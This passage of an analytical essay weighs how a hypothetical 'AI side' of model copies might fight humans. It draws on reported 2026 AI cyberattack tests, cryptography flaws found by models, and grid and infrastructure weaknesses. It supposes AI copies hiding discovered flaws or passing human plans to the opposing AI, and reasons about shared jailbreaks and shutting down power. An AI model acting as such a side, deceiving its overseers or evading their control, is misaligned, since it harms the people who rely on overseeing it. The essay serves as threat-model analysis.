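The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests.

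Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for an attack or responding to one.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines.
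- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

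All 23 successful runs were against the same network, so they show that the models could reliably break into that network, but not how many others they could break into. In a broader test on real systems, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haigh warns against taking the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

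Unrelated designs protect a side partly because an enemy has to study each one separately. If studying one costs $168, an AI side could make one attempt on each of 10,000 different human networks for less than $2 million, all at the same time. Many attempts might fail, but variety would no longer make human networks expensive to attack. Cheap searching would equally reduce the protection an AI side got from running several designs.

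Humans who attacked an AI side would face an active defender, an obstacle that AISI left out. The AI's copies could watch their own network at all hours and respond within seconds. But they might have weaknesses as defenders or attackers. In a sponsored item in the newsletter Big Technology, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, promises to explain why AI agents fall for decoys more often than human hackers do. This is weak evidence, because Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the subject. If the claim is true, though, a decoy that fooled one copy would probably fool many others.

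### Using AI against AI

Humans can use AI to search for flaws too. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also argued that AI gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, and that defenders have a limited "defenders' window" in which to do it (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Two British pilot schemes have already used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

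These tools would be much less useful if they were copies of the opponent. A copy that shared the AI side's goals might hide the flaws it found or pass human plans to that side. Humans could check any attacks it proposed by trying them on a captured copy. But if it reported finding no flaws, they could not easily tell whether it had really looked.

A copy of the opposing AI that stayed loyal to humans would share its weaknesses. The copy would tend to miss the same mistakes, and any jailbreak that worked on the opponent would probably work on the copy too. Humans who released such a jailbreak might disable their own defences, and the AI side could study itself to learn how to attack those defences. But humans could also use a loyal copy to rehearse their attacks.

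Models from another maker would be safer tools, though they would probably share some flaws with the opponent, especially if one had been trained on the other's output. Criminals already combine models from different makers. Big Technology describes hackers who used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI to help attack over 400 Latin American financial targets. A group that depends on three suppliers can continue if one cuts it off.

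Open-weight models have another advantage, which is that nobody can switch them off remotely, but they are usually less capable. On "The Last Ones", an earlier AISI network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, they trailed the leading closed models by about seven months, according to The Decoder. Haigh cites an overall lag of four to six months and expects open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. A lag of this length could be serious in a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while its successors always did.

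The AI side might also tamper with open models before humans download them. ITPro reports that a combination of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes many such models, and gained access to its production database. Access to the database doesn't mean they altered any models, and signatures can help people detect altered files. Still, humans who plan to rely on open models in an emergency would be wise to store tested copies in advance.

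### What humans have in common

Human societies are far more varied than a fleet of identical copies. People disagree about politics and religion, speak different languages, and belong to organisations with separate leaders, so no single message would persuade them all to stop fighting. But people who share no beliefs may still get their electricity from the same grid and buy food through the same payment system. People also have a common biology, so they share physical vulnerabilities.

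The organisations that run essential services often share old weaknesses. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports on the NCSC's review of the year to August 2026, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent deceptive messages, misused valid accounts, or came in through remote access services. In energy and other critical industries, many old systems were never meant to be online and may be difficult to patch.

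Repair is slow because every organisation has to do its own. Big Technology reports that security workers have started calling October 2026 "Black October" because AI was revealing flaws faster than many of them could install patches. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the NCSC's view that finding and patching every flaw by hand can't keep pace with machines. The NCSC also expects well-funded organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while poorer ones fall behind and become more attractive targets. An AI side could therefore look for the least protected hospital or water company to attack.

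Services can sometimes continue after losing part of their computer systems. A cyberattack in November 2026 disrupted some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, regular payments continued, and the department said it would not penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Some services were still offline a week later (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the investigation had not finished. It isn't clear whether payments would have continued if there had been a more determined attempt to stop them.

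### One mathematical finding, many institutions

A flaw in cryptography can affect more systems than a flaw in any one program. Banks, websites and software makers use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Two banks might have different computers, suppliers and programmers, but if they protect their messages with the same mathematical method and somebody finds a way to break it, both are exposed.

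In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had independently discovered flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they were there from the start. Years of use had shown only that nobody had publicly broken the methods, not that they were sound.

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers as well as today's machines. The companies had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. Because they did not name the affected algorithms, outsiders can't yet work out how many institutions depend on them or what an attacker could do.

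The government's response was similar. Three US agencies said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Such upgrades are not always easy, cheap or quick (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix straight away.

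The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Other institutions may take much longer. If half of those still using the old methods switched every six months, an eighth would remain exposed after a year and a half. Those that had switched might also have to keep accepting the old methods for a while, to communicate with customers and partners who hadn't.

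Replacing encryption methods can't protect everything sent before the change. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a government sent a plan in 2025 that has to stay secret until 2035. If an enemy stored the message and learned to break its encryption in 2028, the enemy could read the plan even if the government had switched methods in 2027.

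An AI side would depend on cryptography too. Its copies would need to check that their orders and updates were genuine, and if they used a broken signature method, humans might be able to forge both. A centrally controlled side could probably switch all its copies to a new method faster than thousands of separate institutions could, but it would first need to learn about the weakness. In the real case, defenders gained time because the finders warned them.

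The new standards could also become a monoculture. If most of the world adopts the same few methods, it will share any flaw researchers later find in them. CBS News reports that Anthropic has described a way to use quantum computers against post-quantum encryption, although the threat remains largely hypothetical. The joint statement says that the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, a type of mathematics behind several post-quantum methods.

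Testing the replacements early can remove some bad ones. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used the Claude Mythos Preview model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world was still choosing its new methods. If some of them survived the attacks, people would have more reason to trust them.

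### Would today's flaws last?

Karnofsky's scenario assumes AI systems of roughly human ability, but AI that reached that level would probably not stay there. DSIT's announcement estimated in 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. In April 2026 a model completed The Last Ones for the first time, and by December two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy. An AI side that could improve its models might replace the version humans had studied before the humans were ready to attack it.

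Known flaws are especially likely to disappear. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier ones. These tests would not include a flaw that humans kept secret, but training a new version might still remove it by accident. Suppose a secret flaw has a 30% chance of surviving each new version. Its chance of surviving three versions is then 0.3³, or 2.7%. If humans had collected 100 such flaws, and each survived or disappeared independently, the chance that at least one still worked after three versions would be about 94%. Humans would then have to find out which ones still worked without alerting the AI side.

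A better model may still have flaws, though, and all its copies would share them. In earlier tests, the more accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. New abilities can create new ways to attack a model, since one that learns to use cameras or control machinery has to interpret kinds of input that its predecessor never received.

The cryptography findings partly support this counter-argument, because the methods had weaknesses even though capable people designed them. But finding those weaknesses took the help of advanced AI. A much more capable AI side would probably still have flaws shared across its systems, but humans with weaker tools might take too long to find them. Humans would have a better chance if they had equally capable models from another source, or if the AI side's defences were improving more slowly than its other abilities.

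### Comparing the two sides

| | AI side made of copies | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design | Very high, because the copies have nearly all their flaws in common | Low in beliefs and organisation, but high in much of the software people use |
| Shared infrastructure | Needs electricity, chips, data links and cryptography | Needs most of the same systems, as well as food, water and payments |
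| Speed of repair | Possibly minutes or hours, if the centre still controls the updates | Hours to years, because each owner has to act |
| Ability to function when cut off | Copies keep their skills but stop without power, and may act on old information | People can improvise, but cities soon need outside supplies |

Scattered people could probably keep resisting even after they could no longer run a modern economy, as many insurgents have. AI copies that lost contact could also carry on, but each group would need its own power and hardware.

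The two sides' weaknesses may overlap most in the power supply. If both depended on one grid, humans could stop many of the copies by shutting it down, but they would also harm their own hospitals and water systems. Suppose the AI side's data centres had generator fuel for two days and the hospitals had enough for four. Humans would then have about two days to seize the machines while the data centres had no power and the hospitals still did. If the AI side had built its own power stations, shutting down the public grid would mainly hurt people.
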